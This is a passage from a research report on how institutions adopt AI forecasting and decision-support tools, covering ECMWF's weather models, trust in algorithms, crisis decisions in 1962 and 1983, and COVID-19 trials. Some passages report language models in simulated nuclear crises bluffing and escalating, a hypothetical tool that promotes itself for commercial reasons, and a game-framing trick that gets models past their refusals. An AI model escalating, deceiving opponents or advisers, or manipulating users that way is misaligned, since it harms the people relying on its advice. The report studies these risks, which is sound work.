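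Interviewees thought a senior champion could have changed this. One said that if a few forecasts had appeared in the President's daily briefing, other offices would have wanted the same attention for theirs. This remedy would take little effort but might not last, since champions leave office. Ciocca and colleagues also count Britain's government forecasting platform, Cosmic Bazaar, as a success, so the American outcome was not inevitable.

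### Weather forecasting at ECMWF

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which serves 35 member and cooperating states, went from doubting neural-network forecasts to using them daily much faster. In 2018, its staff published the first paper on replacing the whole medium-range forecast model with a neural network. According to ECMWF's *Machine learning for numerical weather prediction*, weather centres at the time treated the idea as something for researchers to experiment with, and kept using models that calculate the weather from the laws of physics.

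In February 2022 Ryan Keisler, who had no institutional affiliation, published a neural network that beat the American government's global weather model. In November the Chinese company Huawei claimed that its Pangu-Weather beat ECMWF's physics-based model on most variables, and a month later Google DeepMind claimed the same for GraphCast on more than 99% of variables and timescales. Meteorologists had good reason to be suspicious, because the new models tended to produce smoothed-out forecasts, which score well on average error without being more useful. In the tests, the models also started from a dataset that included more recent observations than a live forecast would have.

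ECMWF tested both suspicions directly by running the outside models in real time from early 2023, using the same starting data as its own forecasts. The two suspected advantages accounted for some of the gain but not most of it. ECMWF put the results on its public charts beside its own forecasts, and its *How AI models are transforming weather forecasting* invited users to report what they found. Experienced meteorologists tried the models on the day's weather and generally liked them.

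The centre started its own project that summer and had a first version online by 13 October (ECMWF (2023)). On 25 February 2025 it put the model into operational use alongside the physics model, with round-the-clock support. ECMWF (2025) reported gains of up to 20% on some measures, including tropical cyclone tracks, for about a thousandth of the energy. On 1 July the centre added a version that produces 51 slightly different forecasts to show the range of possible weather. It upgraded both versions in May 2026.

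Building the first version took a few months, and making it operational took another 16. Counting from Huawei's claim, the whole process took 27 months. AI labour might have shortened the building, but the centre spent much of the remaining time watching the model run and changing it after users commented. The centre also knew where the model was unreliable. The first operational version greatly underestimated the strength of tropical cyclones, and Pinnington, Prieto Nemesio and Moldovan acknowledge in *Operational release of AIFS Single 1.0* that it struggled with small-scale extremes in general, although it had forecast a once-in-a-century snowfall on the American Gulf Coast four days ahead.

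### Why weather forecasting was faster

Much of the difference in adoption comes from how quickly forecasts can be checked. ECMWF's model starts a new forecast every six hours, and within days forecasters can measure its error against observations, in the same units for the old model and the new one. The prediction market's questions took weeks or months to settle, and the reports it competed with used words like "likely" instead of numbers that could be compared.

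But forecasting is also the weather centre's whole job, while the intelligence agencies had the research and the participants but no office whose job was to use the results. ECMWF's governing council backed the machine learning project, and the centre had been running courses on the subject since 2022. Its users already worked with numerical forecasts, so the new model fit how they worked. The centre also had decades of weather records, which it had processed into a consistent dataset for other reasons, and nearly all the new models were trained on that dataset.

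It is hard to say from two cases how much each factor contributed. The Cipher Brief article offers a useful comparison because it covers one set of agencies, with the same rules and politics. These agencies adopted AI quickly for satellite imagery, intercepted communications and open sources, which the article attributes to plentiful data and measurable results. Clandestine work and analysts' own judgements have been harder to speed up. The NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, already uses automatic translation across more than 90 languages, while CIA officials are still working out how analysts should cite insights from AI.

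A tool for judging whether an AI company's safeguards are sound would look more like the second group. The people who need it are not used to numerical forecasts on the subject, and the outcomes may take years to appear. For such tools, the earlier model's default lag of 12 months looks optimistic.

### Having a tool and relying on it

Most figures on AI uptake measure access or use. In the US Census Bureau's survey of businesses, the share of firms using AI rose from 18% in November 2025 to 22% in July 2026, about half a percentage point a month. At that pace, half of all firms would use it by early 2031, though adoption is rarely that steady. Using AI can also mean anything from drafting an advertisement to approving a loan.

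The US Government Accountability Office counted 282 uses of generative AI at 11 federal agencies in 2024, up from 32 in 2023. In Pennsylvania, 175 state employees who tried ChatGPT reported saving an average of 95 minutes on each day they used it. In Britain, the Government Digital Service gave Microsoft's Copilot assistant to 20,000 officials in late 2024, and they reported saving 26 minutes a day. The Department for Business and Trade ran its own Copilot trial over the same months and found no robust evidence that the time savings had made people more productive. The main limitation of these trials is that none measured whether the tools changed anyone's decisions. They also used models that are now old, and people's estimates of their own time savings are unreliable.

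Foresight experts, who help organisations plan for possible futures, are closer to the intended users of epistemic AI. In mid-2025 the OECD and the World Economic Forum surveyed 167 of them in 55 countries, and two-thirds already used AI in some part of their work. The World Economic Forum's *What AI's role in strategic foresight tells us about the future* reports that most of these users relied on it early in the process, to find and summarise material. Fewer used it to challenge their own ideas, and building it into the whole process was rare. Their main worry was the quality of the output, and public-sector teams held back because of confidential data. The two-thirds figure may include both a respondent who asks a chatbot for background reading and one whose minister changes policy because of a forecast.

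The prediction market had thousands of users but almost no influence on reports, so counting logins would have overstated its effect. A better measure for a reasoning tool would be how often decision records mention it, and how often the final decision differs from the one the decision-maker wrote down before using it.

### When people trust advice from an algorithm

Trust in a tool depends on more than its accuracy. In experiments published in 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a human's on questions such as how well business students would do. Participants who had seen the model make mistakes were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the human. The researchers later found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

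Good probability forecasts often look wrong. If a perfectly calibrated tool gives each of ten independent events a 90% chance, there is about a 65% chance that at least one won't happen. Someone who stops listening to the tool after its first apparent miss will therefore probably abandon it within ten forecasts.

Other people trust algorithms too readily. Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported in 2019 that members of the public followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. National security professionals who made forecasts regularly gave the same advice less weight, which made them less accurate. Over-reliance can also lead to mistakes. In a 2023 experiment with 758 management consultants, those given GPT-4 for a problem chosen to be beyond its abilities were 19 percentage points less likely to get the right answer than those who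 worked alone. A 2024 analysis of 106 experiments, by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues, found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two did alone.

Together, these studies suggest that experts with long careers, who make many of the critical decisions, may be the slowest to trust a good tool, and that their less experienced staff trust a bad one. Training people to recognize where a tool fails should help both groups, but somebody has to learn that first, which takes experience with the tool. One official interviewed by Samotin and colleagues doubted that statistics would persuade anyone, and thought a few stories of a forecast that had helped a senior policymaker would do more than any rigorous study of accuracy. He may be right about how trust forms, but a few stories can also make a poor tool look good.

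### How long a track record takes

Users need enough outcomes to tell skill from luck before they can know whether a tool deserves trust. Suppose a tool gives each of a set of events a 90% chance, and a tester wants to check whether such events happen only 80% of the time. If the tester accepts a 5% risk of rejecting a sound tool and a 20% risk of passing an overconfident one, they need about 70 independent outcomes. For rare dangers, they need far more. With the same risks of error, it takes about 800 outcomes to tell whether events that a tool puts at 1% actually happen 2% of the time.

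A weather model that runs four times a day produces 70 forecasts in under three weeks, though consecutive forecasts share the same weather, so they provide less evidence than independent ones. A ministry that asks one serious question a month would need nearly six years to reach 70. AI labour can help by writing many questions and forecasting them all at once, so that the ministry gets 70 answers in the time it would take to get one. But questions about the same few companies and governments are not independent, since one unexpected event can make all the forecasts wrong.

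Forecasting programmes are tempted to ask whichever questions resolve soonest. According to the Federation of American Scientists memo, IARPA's tournaments asked many questions quickly and chose ones that were easy to write and settle, at the expense of relevance to policy. One official told Samotin and colleagues that forecasting tools had made analysis "more accurate rather than more useful." A programme for epistemic AI will face the same choice, because the questions that build a track record fastest are often the ones decision-makers care about least. The memo recommends having users help write the questions from the start, which would build the record a little more slowly but produce one that people want to read.

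A tool's track record also loses some of its value when the underlying model changes, which now happens several times a year. This is a reason for an institution to build its own record of scoring tools, which it can keep using if it changes supplier, rather than wait for a supplier with a long record.

### Trust lock-in

Early adoption could do harm because people adopt tools they trust and trust tools that many others have adopted, so an early tool might keep its place after better ones appear. Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden call this trust lock-in. Somebody might build a tool that looks neutral and quietly use it to push an agenda. More probably, they think, a mediocre product would win users first and then, for commercial reasons, promote itself and disparage its rivals when people asked it for recommendations. The worry is greatest for fact-checking, where a trusted tool would strongly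 influence what people believe and few of them could detect its mistakes.

A society that waits until 2029 to commit to a tool will get a better one than if it commits in 2027. But Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden argue in the Forethought article that some tool will get the first-mover advantage whenever the race starts, so if the people who worry about lock-in hold back, they leave the advantage to people who don't. They add that automated research makes this more urgent, because good editorial judgement currently gives responsible builders an edge in fact-checking, and that edge will shrink once computing power matters more.

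The reply is convincing about who should build the first tool, but less so about when. Some tool may always come first, but one built in 2027 would be weaker than one built in 2029, and its users would know less about how to judge it. Whether that matters depends on how hard it is to switch. If switching is easy, users mostly learn from the early tool what they need from its successor, then replace it. But if staff, contracts and laws have adapted to the early tool, starting sooner could leave an institution worse off in the critical period than starting later with no tool to replace.

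The two histories above show little sign of lock-in, at least among professionals who compare forecasts with outcomes. ECMWF had spent decades on its physics model, which its staff had built and its users trusted, yet it gave outside models a public trial within months of their appearing. At the intelligence agencies, the new tools never became established enough to be hard to remove. But members of the public who ask an assistant whether a news story is true rarely find out later whether the answer was right, and most aren't comparing its answers with another source's.

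Sixty percent of the officials whom Samotin and colleagues interviewed wanted to require analysts to mention the crowd's forecast and explain any disagreement with it. Others predicted that people would comply only as a formality and resent the rule. Such a requirement would have overcome the indifference that ended the market, but if it named a particular supplier, that supplier would be very hard to remove. The rule could avoid this by referring to whichever forecaster has the best independently scored record over the past year, though someone would have to do the scoring.

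### Audits and open records

Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden's main remedy for lock-in is to let outsiders inspect how a tool works and measure how it behaves, so that evidence can settle disputes about which tool to trust. ECMWF did much of this for weather forecasting. It published forecasts from its rivals' models alongside its own, released software that let anyone run the rival models, and later released its own model with the data, so users who doubted the centre could check for themselves.

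A company's own record of its performance is much weaker evidence. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) reports one founder's claim that his AI turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months. Alexander believes him, and profits on a public market are at least harder to invent than a benchmark score. But readers hear from the founders whose systems won. Suppose a firm runs 20 versions of a forecaster with no skill, each with an even chance of beating a benchmark in any quarter. The chance that at least one version beats it four quarters in a row is almost three in four, and the firm can advertise that version. An open record therefore has to include every version the firm entered, with the date of each forecast, before anyone knows the outcome.

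Secrecy limits this for governments. The agencies ran their market on a classified network, and a published list of questions would reveal to rivals what officials worry about. Of the 18 interviewed officials who gave a view, nine preferred only an unclassified platform, six wanted both kinds and three wanted only a classified one. An agency could score tools publicly on ordinary questions and privately on sensitive ones, then check whether the tools ranked the same on both.

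Audits are also limited on questions that have no agreed answer. An auditor can usefully show that a fact-checker treats two parties differently, or that an adviser changes its view to please the person asking. On a question such as the moral status of AI systems, the auditor would have to examine the tool's reasoning and its maker's incentives.

Independent scoring costs less than building the tools, so Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden suggest that organisations with good incentives and small budgets concentrate on it. Such scoring is hard to sustain. Foretell, INFER and then RAND's initiative hosted one public record of this kind, which lasted seven seasons. Developers of a new AI forecaster can still read the 298 scored questions, but they can't enter it in the contest.

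## How do people decide under extreme time pressure, and can AI advice help them?

A reasoning tool's track record mostly comes from forecasts that people had time to read and think about. In the critical period, some of its users would be frightened and in a hurry. Psychologists disagree about how much these conditions impair judgement.

### Threat, haste and expertise

Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981), in *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, argued that individuals, groups and organisations react to serious threats in similar ways. They take in less information, and control passes to fewer people higher up. Both changes push them towards the response they have practised most. An AI company that had always dealt with faults by patching a model and carrying on would tend to do the same under threat.

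Staw and colleagues built this argument from earlier research and ran no new experiments. Sutcliffe and Vogus (2003) point out that the argument never treated rigidity as always harmful, since a practised response is often the right one. Rigidity is most dangerous when the threat is large and unfamiliar. More than four decades after the original paper, DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues (2025), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, found the theory popular but little developed. Researchers still need to establish which kinds of threat cause rigidity and under what conditions.

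The psychologist Gary Klein studied experienced fire commanders in the 1980s and found that they rarely compared options. A commander recognised the type of fire, thought of an action that had worked before, imagined carrying it out, and went ahead if he saw no problem. Klein thought this usually worked well. In 2009 he and Daniel Kahneman, who is known for his research on errors of judgement, agreed that such intuition should be trusted only if the situation follows regular patterns and the expert has had enough practice and feedback to learn them. Firefighting meets both conditions fairly well, but nobody has had that kind of practice with an AI system that resists being shut down.

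Staw's group and Klein therefore describe similar behaviour but expect different results, and much of the difference comes from how familiar the situation is. The psychologist Irving Janis, who was more concerned with groups, used the word "groupthink" in the 1970s for what happens when members of a close-knit group want agreement so much that they stop examining alternatives. He blamed it for the failed American-backed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961. But he chose his cases knowing how they had ended, and later experiments have given his theory only mixed support.

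Experiments on time pressure alone also conflict. In *Should Intelligence Tests Be Speeded or Unspeeded?*, a 20-minute limit on a reasoning test lowered accuracy by about a third of a standard deviation, although most participants could comfortably finish in that time. But *Do nurses reason 'adaptively' in time limited situations* found that a 20-second limit had little effect on nurses' judgements about simulated patients, possibly because the nurses worked faster. Under heavier pressure, people also tend to change their method, using fewer facts, giving more weight to bad consequences and searching less widely across the alternatives, according to research reviewed in *Impact of a Search Engine on Clinical Decisions*.

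### The Cuban missile crisis

An American spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba on 14 October 1962, and President Kennedy saw the evidence on 16 October. That day he told Adlai Stevenson, his ambassador to the United Nations, that he supposed the alternatives were to "go in by air and wipe them out" or to disable the weapons by other means. Stevenson wanted to look for a peaceful solution before any air strike. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who headed the armed forces, favoured a wide attack and agreed that they would rather do nothing than strike only the missiles.

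*Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis on 16 October 1962*, published by University of Virginia Press, transcribes a tape of that evening's discussion. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, expected an approach to Castro and Khrushchev to fail, and thought it would almost rule out a later attack. He also outlined an option the group had not yet discussed, keeping Cuba under open surveillance and blockading any further offensive weapons. Kennedy eventually chose this option, but the first day's discussion was mainly about how much to bomb.

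The group also heard estimates of how long it had. Marshall Carter, the deputy head of the CIA, estimated that the missiles could be fully operational within two weeks, though he accepted that one might be ready much sooner. McNamara said the air force could strike on 20 October at the earliest. General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, wanted two or three more days of photographs first and saw "no hurry in our book". Some advisers also tested the evidence. McNamara had spent part of the day trying to prove that the missiles were not medium-range, and had failed. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, kept asking how anyone knew what a given Soviet missile could do.

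Kennedy kept the discovery secret until 22 October, which gave his advisers six days to argue. The case for a quick strike weakened as they learned more about it. By 21 October, according to Teaching American History's *Notes on Meeting with President Kennedy During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1962), American intelligence had located about 30 of an estimated 48 missiles, and Taylor said a strike could destroy at best 90% of the known ones. That would have left about 21 missiles intact.

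Kennedy announced the blockade on 22 October, calling it a quarantine. According to the National Security Archive's *The Pentagon during the Cuban Missile Crisis*, he and his advisers supervised it closely to give the Soviets as much time as possible to react and to stop the navy from boarding a ship too soon. On 27 October a Soviet missile shot down an American spy plane over Cuba, and the Joint Chiefs again recommended air strikes and an invasion. The next day Khrushchev announced he would withdraw the missiles. In return Kennedy promised publicly not to invade Cuba and privately to remove American missiles from Turkey.

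The crisis partly fits the theories. Control passed to a small group around the president, as Staw and colleagues would predict. But the group looked for more information, and on the first evening McNamara was preparing seven spy planes after weeks without a flight over western Cuba. Janis cited the crisis as an example of a group that avoided groupthink, partly because Kennedy stayed away from some meetings so that his advisers would speak freely.

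Even with the extra time, American intelligence never identified nearly 100 short-range nuclear weapons that the Soviets had in Cuba, including cruise missiles 15 miles from the base at Guantánamo. Analysts spotted launchers for some of these weapons on 25 October, but policymakers learned only in 1992 that the warheads had been there. *The Cuban Missile Crisis* (Heitchue, 2022) also lists the number of Soviet troops and the nuclear torpedoes on Soviet submarines among the things American intelligence missed. On 2 November Taylor told Kennedy that the invasion plans were "adequate and feasible" as long as nobody used battlefield nuclear weapons. Even without them, the planners expected 18,500 American casualties in the first ten days.

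Carter had reported on 16 October that there was no evidence of nuclear warheads near the launchers, but a Soviet ship had already delivered warheads to Cuba on 4 October. Failing to see something is weak evidence that it is absent when the search would probably miss it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the advisers thought there was a 50% chance that warheads were in Cuba, and that the photographs had a one-in-five chance of showing them if they were there. Seeing none should have lowered the probability only to about 44%.

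Kennedy therefore made a better decision without learning the most important fact, whether the warheads had arrived. A blockade was less dangerous than an invasion either way, and days of argument let his advisers see its advantages. The crisis is only one case, and luck played a part. On 27 October the American navy dropped practice depth charges on a Soviet submarine armed with a nuclear torpedo, and by some accounts the submarine's captain wanted to fire it.

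### A decision with only minutes

Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, was on duty at an early-warning centre on 26 September 1983 when the computers reported the launch of an American missile, followed by four more. He had minutes to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He later said he had expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles and had not fully trusted the new satellite system. Ground radar showed no missiles. He reported a false alarm, though he said afterwards that he had been far from sure. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for missile launches.

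Kennedy's advisers had days to find an option they had not considered at first, while Petrov could only accept or reject the computer's warning. He could reject it because he already knew what an attack would probably look like and where the system might be weak, which he would not have had time to learn during the alarm.

### Experiments on AI advice in a hurry

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues asked 316 people to solve logic puzzles in which they chose a medicine for a sick alien. Participants had 20 minutes to treat as many aliens as they could. Half of them also saw two countdowns, one for the whole session and one suggesting 60 seconds per alien. The best medicine scored one point, a correct but inferior one half a point, and a wrong one nothing. Some participants got no advice, some saw an AI recommendation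 with each puzzle, and some saw it only after giving their own answer, which they could then change. The AI recommended the best medicine in 60% of cases, an inferior one in 20% and a wrong one in 20%, for a score of 70%.

The table gives the main results. The columns for bad advice show how often people gave the AI's answer when it was wrong or inferior.

| Condition | Score, no timer | Seconds per puzzle, no timer | Gave the AI's bad answer, no timer | Score, timer | Seconds per puzzle, timer | Gave the AI's bad answer, timer |
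|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 66% | 86 | – | 51% | 44 | – |
| Advice with the puzzle | 77% | 76 | 41% | 74% | 41 | 59% |
| Advice after own answer | 79% | 79 | 36% | 76% | 55 | 44% |

The timer lowered scores by 15 points for people without advice, but by only three for people with it. Advice that appeared with the puzzle therefore raised scores by 23 points under time pressure, compared with 11 without it. People in a hurry also checked the advice less. It was wrong or inferior 40% of the time, and in those cases they gave the AI's answer 59% of the time. About 24% of all their answers therefore repeated bad advice, compared with 16% without a timer.

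These results apply most directly to problems where the AI does better than an unaided person in a hurry. Under time pressure, people without advice scored 51% and the AI scored 70%, so even agreeing with it carelessly would have helped them. On an unfamiliar strategic question, nobody would know whether the AI or the person was better. The puzzles also had all the information on the screen and came with easily checked explanations, and the participants were members of the public with nothing serious at stake.

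Specialists seem to resist bad advice better. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then two weeks later with AI predictions. They made half of each set of estimates under time pressure. The AI was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. It improved the experts' overall performance and reduced the effect of time pressure. The researchers counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of a 25% threshold used in genetic testing. In about 7% of the assisted estimates, an expert who had been right alone switched to a wrong answer after seeing a wrong prediction.

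The 7% is not directly comparable with the 24% from the puzzles, because Rosbach and colleagues counted only correct answers that people abandoned, while Swaroop and colleagues also counted cases in which a person might have made the same mistake alone. Time pressure made the puzzle-solvers repeat bad advice more often. It did not make the experts abandon correct answers more often, but when they did, their errors were larger under time pressure. More experienced experts relied on the AI less. Other studies disagree about whether people rely on automation more or less when time is short, and Rosbach and colleagues suspect that it depends on the task.

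Advice that takes time to use loses much of its value when people are in a hurry. In *How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making*, participants answered clinical questions first from memory and then with a search engine for medical literature. Searching raised the share of correct answers by 28.6 percentage points under low time pressure but by only 10.3 points under high pressure. Because the tool was the same, the difference came largely from how much information people had time to find and use.

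### Language models in simulated crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two nuclear-armed powers in 21 games. In each turn, both sides assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, announced what they intended to do and then privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Twelve games had a deadline written into the scenario. The other nine had no stated deadline but stopped after 40 turns.

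GPT-5.2 and Claude performed very differently when games had deadlines. GPT-5.2 lost every game without a deadline and won 75% of those with one, while Claude won every game without a deadline and only a third of those with one. Payne scored actions on a scale where 450 meant using battlefield nuclear weapons and 1,000 meant all-out nuclear war. GPT-5.2's median peak score per game was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one. It reached 1,000 twice, both times because the game randomly replaced its chosen action with a more extreme one to simulate accidents. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war.

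No model chose any of the eight options that conceded something to the other side, even when it was losing. A model that advised a leader in the same way would leave out concessions, yet the 1962 settlement of the Cuban missile crisis depended on Kennedy giving up the missiles in Turkey.

The models often predicted their opponents well in the long games, but under deadlines they identified warning signs and still forecast restraint. Gemini flagged that GPT-5.2's empty threats might be hiding preparations for a real strike, then predicted another threat and lost to a nuclear attack. An AI adviser that reported only its final forecast would have left out that warning.

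Payne acknowledges that he could not fully separate the effect of deadlines from that of the scenarios, because the games with deadlines also had different storylines. He also summarises a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues, which compared language models with national security experts in an imagined US-China crisis. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the researchers described the scenario.

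Such games cannot show how a model would advise a real president. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a game for nine models in which only the language of the prompt varies. Several of the models refuse to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine will make that choice as a move in an academic game. A model may therefore behave differently in a real crisis, when the choice is not presented as a game. The games also reward winning, and Payne's include no staff to object, no public and no ally to consult. Payne ran only 21 games, and companies have since replaced the models he tested, so the results are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it would.

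### What a tool for the critical period would need

Nobody has tested a reasoning tool in the kind of crisis the timing argument is about, so what follows is inference from the evidence above.

Users should practise with the tool beforehand, on hard cases and against a clock. Petrov doubted his satellites because of knowledge he already had. In the puzzle experiment, people who relied too much on bad advice in the first ten minutes tended to do the same in the last ten, so a team could use practice to find out which members need to slow down. *Reexamining threat rigidity* (2009) recommends methods from aviation and other dangerous industries, such as crew resource management, which trains crews to share information and question the captain. Practice on familiar emergencies could strengthen the wrong habit, so exercises should include situations where the usual response fails.

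The tool also has to give a short, useful answer within minutes. Payne's models wrote about 780,000 words over 329 turns, or roughly 1,200 words per side per turn. A leader reading 250 words a minute would need about five minutes to read one side's reasoning for a single turn, which could be most of the time available in a decision like Petrov's.

Any answer should distinguish "we found no warheads" from "there are probably no warheads", and state how likely the search was to find them. A tool could also list the options the group has rejected, why it rejected each one, and what new fact would justify reconsidering it. In 1962 the list would have included a negotiated missile trade, and the number of missiles an air strike would miss would have counted in favour of the blockade. It would help counter the narrowing of attention that Staw and colleagues describe, and would also help when models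 never suggest a concession.

Disagreement is harder for a tool to supply. On 17 October 1962 an advisory group to the Joint Chiefs tended to rule out a Soviet attack on the American missiles in Turkey, while McNamara and his deputy were worried about one. A tool could show both views and the assumption they differ on. It could also produce several opinions of its own, but opinions from one model may share the same mistake. Opinions from different models and from people who have not seen the tool's answer would be more independent.

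One way to get those opinions is for each person to write down a judgement before seeing the advice. In the experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, this cut the rate at which people under time pressure gave the AI's bad answers from 59% to 44%, but took 14 more seconds per puzzle. An exploratory analysis suggested that it mainly benefited people who relied heavily on the AI. Their score on hard puzzles rose from 55% to 70%, whereas the others did about as well when they saw the advice at once. A group with hours to decide can easily spend a third more time, but a group with four minutes may do better to show the advice immediately and assign one person to argue against it.

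### Would faster advice only speed up the decision?

Fast AI advice might lead people to decide in minutes when they could have taken days. On the first evening of the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a good planning tool could have produced a detailed air strike plan for a group already leaning towards a strike. If the rival government had a similar tool, each side might also hurry because it expected the other to. Payne cites the scholar James Johnson's argument that AI could make nuclear deterrence less stable by shortening the time for decisions.

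The puzzle experiment suggests that advice can improve accuracy without much effect on speed. Under the timer, people who saw the advice with the puzzle answered in 41 seconds, against 44 for those without it, and scored 23 points higher. Without the timer, those who saw the advice were ten seconds faster and still scored higher. But in an earlier experiment by the same researchers, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without a timer, and they kept working quickly after the timer was gone. Swaroop and colleagues think people had learned to do the task fast and kept doing so even where it made them less accurate.

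The experiments therefore support AI advice for people who must answer quickly anyway, on problems where the AI is usually right and its reasons are easy to check. They do not show that people will use the time they save to think. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) cites a study in which people who spent little time on a writing task adopted more of an AI assistant's opinions, so saving time could also reduce independent judgement. An organisation used to moving fast may act as soon as the tool answers.

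A tool could counter this by estimating how long a decision can safely wait and what the group would learn in the meantime. Carter's two-week estimate did something similar for Kennedy by showing there was time to take more photographs and consider a blockade. Companies in 2026 set many of their own deadlines, so they could often have waited. But such estimates can be dangerously wrong, and even Carter could not rule out that one missile would be ready within days.

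## Does decision support built before a crisis work better than support improvised during it?

Carter could estimate how long Kennedy had because the CIA already had spy planes and analysts who knew Soviet missiles. These planes and analysts were part of the president's decision support, which is the data, models, people and procedures organised to inform a decision-maker. The timing argument depends on the assumption that support organised before a crisis works better than support improvised during one. The COVID-19 pandemic is the best-documented test of that assumption, because in 2020 prepared and improvised systems were used on the same problems in the same months.

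### Clinical trials

In the spring of 2020, doctors needed to know which existing drugs kept COVID-19 patients alive. The reliable way to find out is a randomised trial, which assigns patients by chance to a drug or to ordinary care. One group of researchers had already prepared such a trial, REMAP-CAP, which they conceived after the 2009 influenza pandemic, according to *The Rise of Adaptive Platform Trials in Critical Care*. It is a platform trial, in which one standing protocol tests several treatments at once and researchers add or drop treatments as results come in. Design work began in 2014, and the team registered the trial in April 2016, according to *Adaptive Bayesian Clinical Trials*. It then enrolled patients with severe pneumonia, and its protocol included a pandemic mode that the team could switch on.

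*Clinical trials and their impact on policy during COVID-19* quotes researchers who recalled a "low sense of urgency for pandemic preparedness" and said that payments to hospitals could hardly compete with those from other studies.

Preparation for the British RECOVERY trial began years after preparation for REMAP-CAP. RECOVERY's investigators began drafting the protocol on 9 March 2020, submitted it for approval on 13 March and enrolled the first patient on 19 March, according to *Experiences of the Data Monitoring Committee for the RECOVERY trial*. REMAP-CAP enrolled its first COVID-19 patient on 9 March, so its years of preparation gave it a ten-day lead.

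In the table comparing the two trials, RECOVERY's enrolment figure comes from *Improving patient recruitment to randomised trials can be cost-effective*, and REMAP-CAP's comes from its investigators' September 2020 report in the medical journal *JAMA*.

| | REMAP-CAP | RECOVERY |
|---|---|---|
| Design work began | 2014 | 9 March 2020 |
| First COVID-19 patient | 9 March 2020 | 19 March 2020 |
| COVID-19 patients enrolled by mid-June 2020 | 614, in intensive care | 11,303, in 176 hospitals |
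| Findings by mid-June 2020 | No firm answer yet | Hydroxychloroquine did not help; dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths |
| Later findings | Tocilizumab and sarilumab, which calm the immune system, reduced deaths in intensive care (January 2021) | Lopinavir-ritonavir, an HIV treatment, did not help; tocilizumab reduced deaths among a wider group of patients (February 2021) |

RECOVERY, the improvised trial, enrolled about 18 times as many patients as REMAP-CAP, the prepared one, in roughly the same number of weeks. Among RECOVERY's patients on ventilators, 29% of those given dexamethasone died within 28 days, against 41% of those on ordinary care. REMAP-CAP's team was testing a similar steroid, hydrocortisone, and stopped the day after RECOVERY announced its result. From the 403 patients in that comparison, the team estimated a 93% chance that a fixed course was better than no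 steroid, short of the 99% the trial required. REMAP-CAP was heading towards the same answer when RECOVERY reached it. REMAP-CAP was later the first to show that tocilizumab worked.

Most other COVID-19 drug trials could not give a reliable answer. Kevin Bugin and Janet Woodcock of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviewed trials registered around the world, with 2,895 arms (groups of patients given a particular treatment). Only about 5% of the arms were in trials that were randomised and large enough to give a reliable answer.

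Trial size matters because even a good drug may save only a few patients in every hundred. Across RECOVERY's dexamethasone comparison, 25.7% of patients on ordinary care died, compared with 22.9% of those on the drug. A trial with two equal groups needs about 7,400 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small. A trial of 100 patients would detect it about 6% of the time, hardly more often than it would report a difference for a useless drug. Seventy-five such trials would together have had enough patients, but only if they had all followed one protocol.

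RECOVERY's investigators improvised the trial's protocol but built little else from scratch. They borrowed its design from ISIS-2, a 1980s heart attack trial that minimized the work of enrolling patients so that busy hospitals could take part, according to *Large simple randomized controlled trials*. They also used NHS DigiTrials, a platform that combines patient data from across the health service. Regulators cut approval times from months to days, and the government ordered the health service to share patient records for COVID-19 purposes. *How COVID-19 has changed medical research funding* attributes the speed of British trials to long-standing support for doctors who do research.

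Even a finished protocol needs this kind of local support. *Implementation of the Randomized Embedded Multifactorial Adaptive Platform for COVID-19 (REMAP-COVID) trial* (Huang, McVerry and colleagues, 2021) reports that the first American hospital group to run REMAP-CAP's ready-made design had to win over its leaders, build the trial into daily care, arrange for patients to consent remotely, satisfy regulators, change its usual way of managing trials, and fit the trial around other COVID-19 studies.

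### Forecasts

Before 2013, US researchers had many influenza models, but they mostly published results months or years late and measured success in different ways, according to *Redefining pandemic preparedness*. That year the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) launched a contest in which teams predicted the influenza season week by week. It repeated the contest every season until the COVID-19 pandemic and built a group of forecasters who worked with its staff.

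The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub grew out of these contests. The CDC and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst launched it in early April 2020 to collect forecasts from many teams and combine them every week. *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset* (Cramer, Huang and colleagues, 2022) reports that for the first month the hub's staff downloaded other people's forecasts from the internet and converted them to a common format. The first combined forecast of deaths dates from 13 April.

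By then officials were already using a different model, which the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington had released in late March. It fitted statistical curves to reported deaths. In *Learning as We Go* (2020), Marchant and colleagues compared its first version with daily deaths. In 51% to 76% of states, the actual number fell outside the range that should have contained it 95% of the time. In April IHME forecast about 60,000 American deaths in the first wave. The country passed that figure before the end of the month and had more than 125,000 deaths by 1 July (James, Salomon and colleagues, *The Use and Misuse of Mathematical Modeling for Infectious Disease Policymaking*, 2021).

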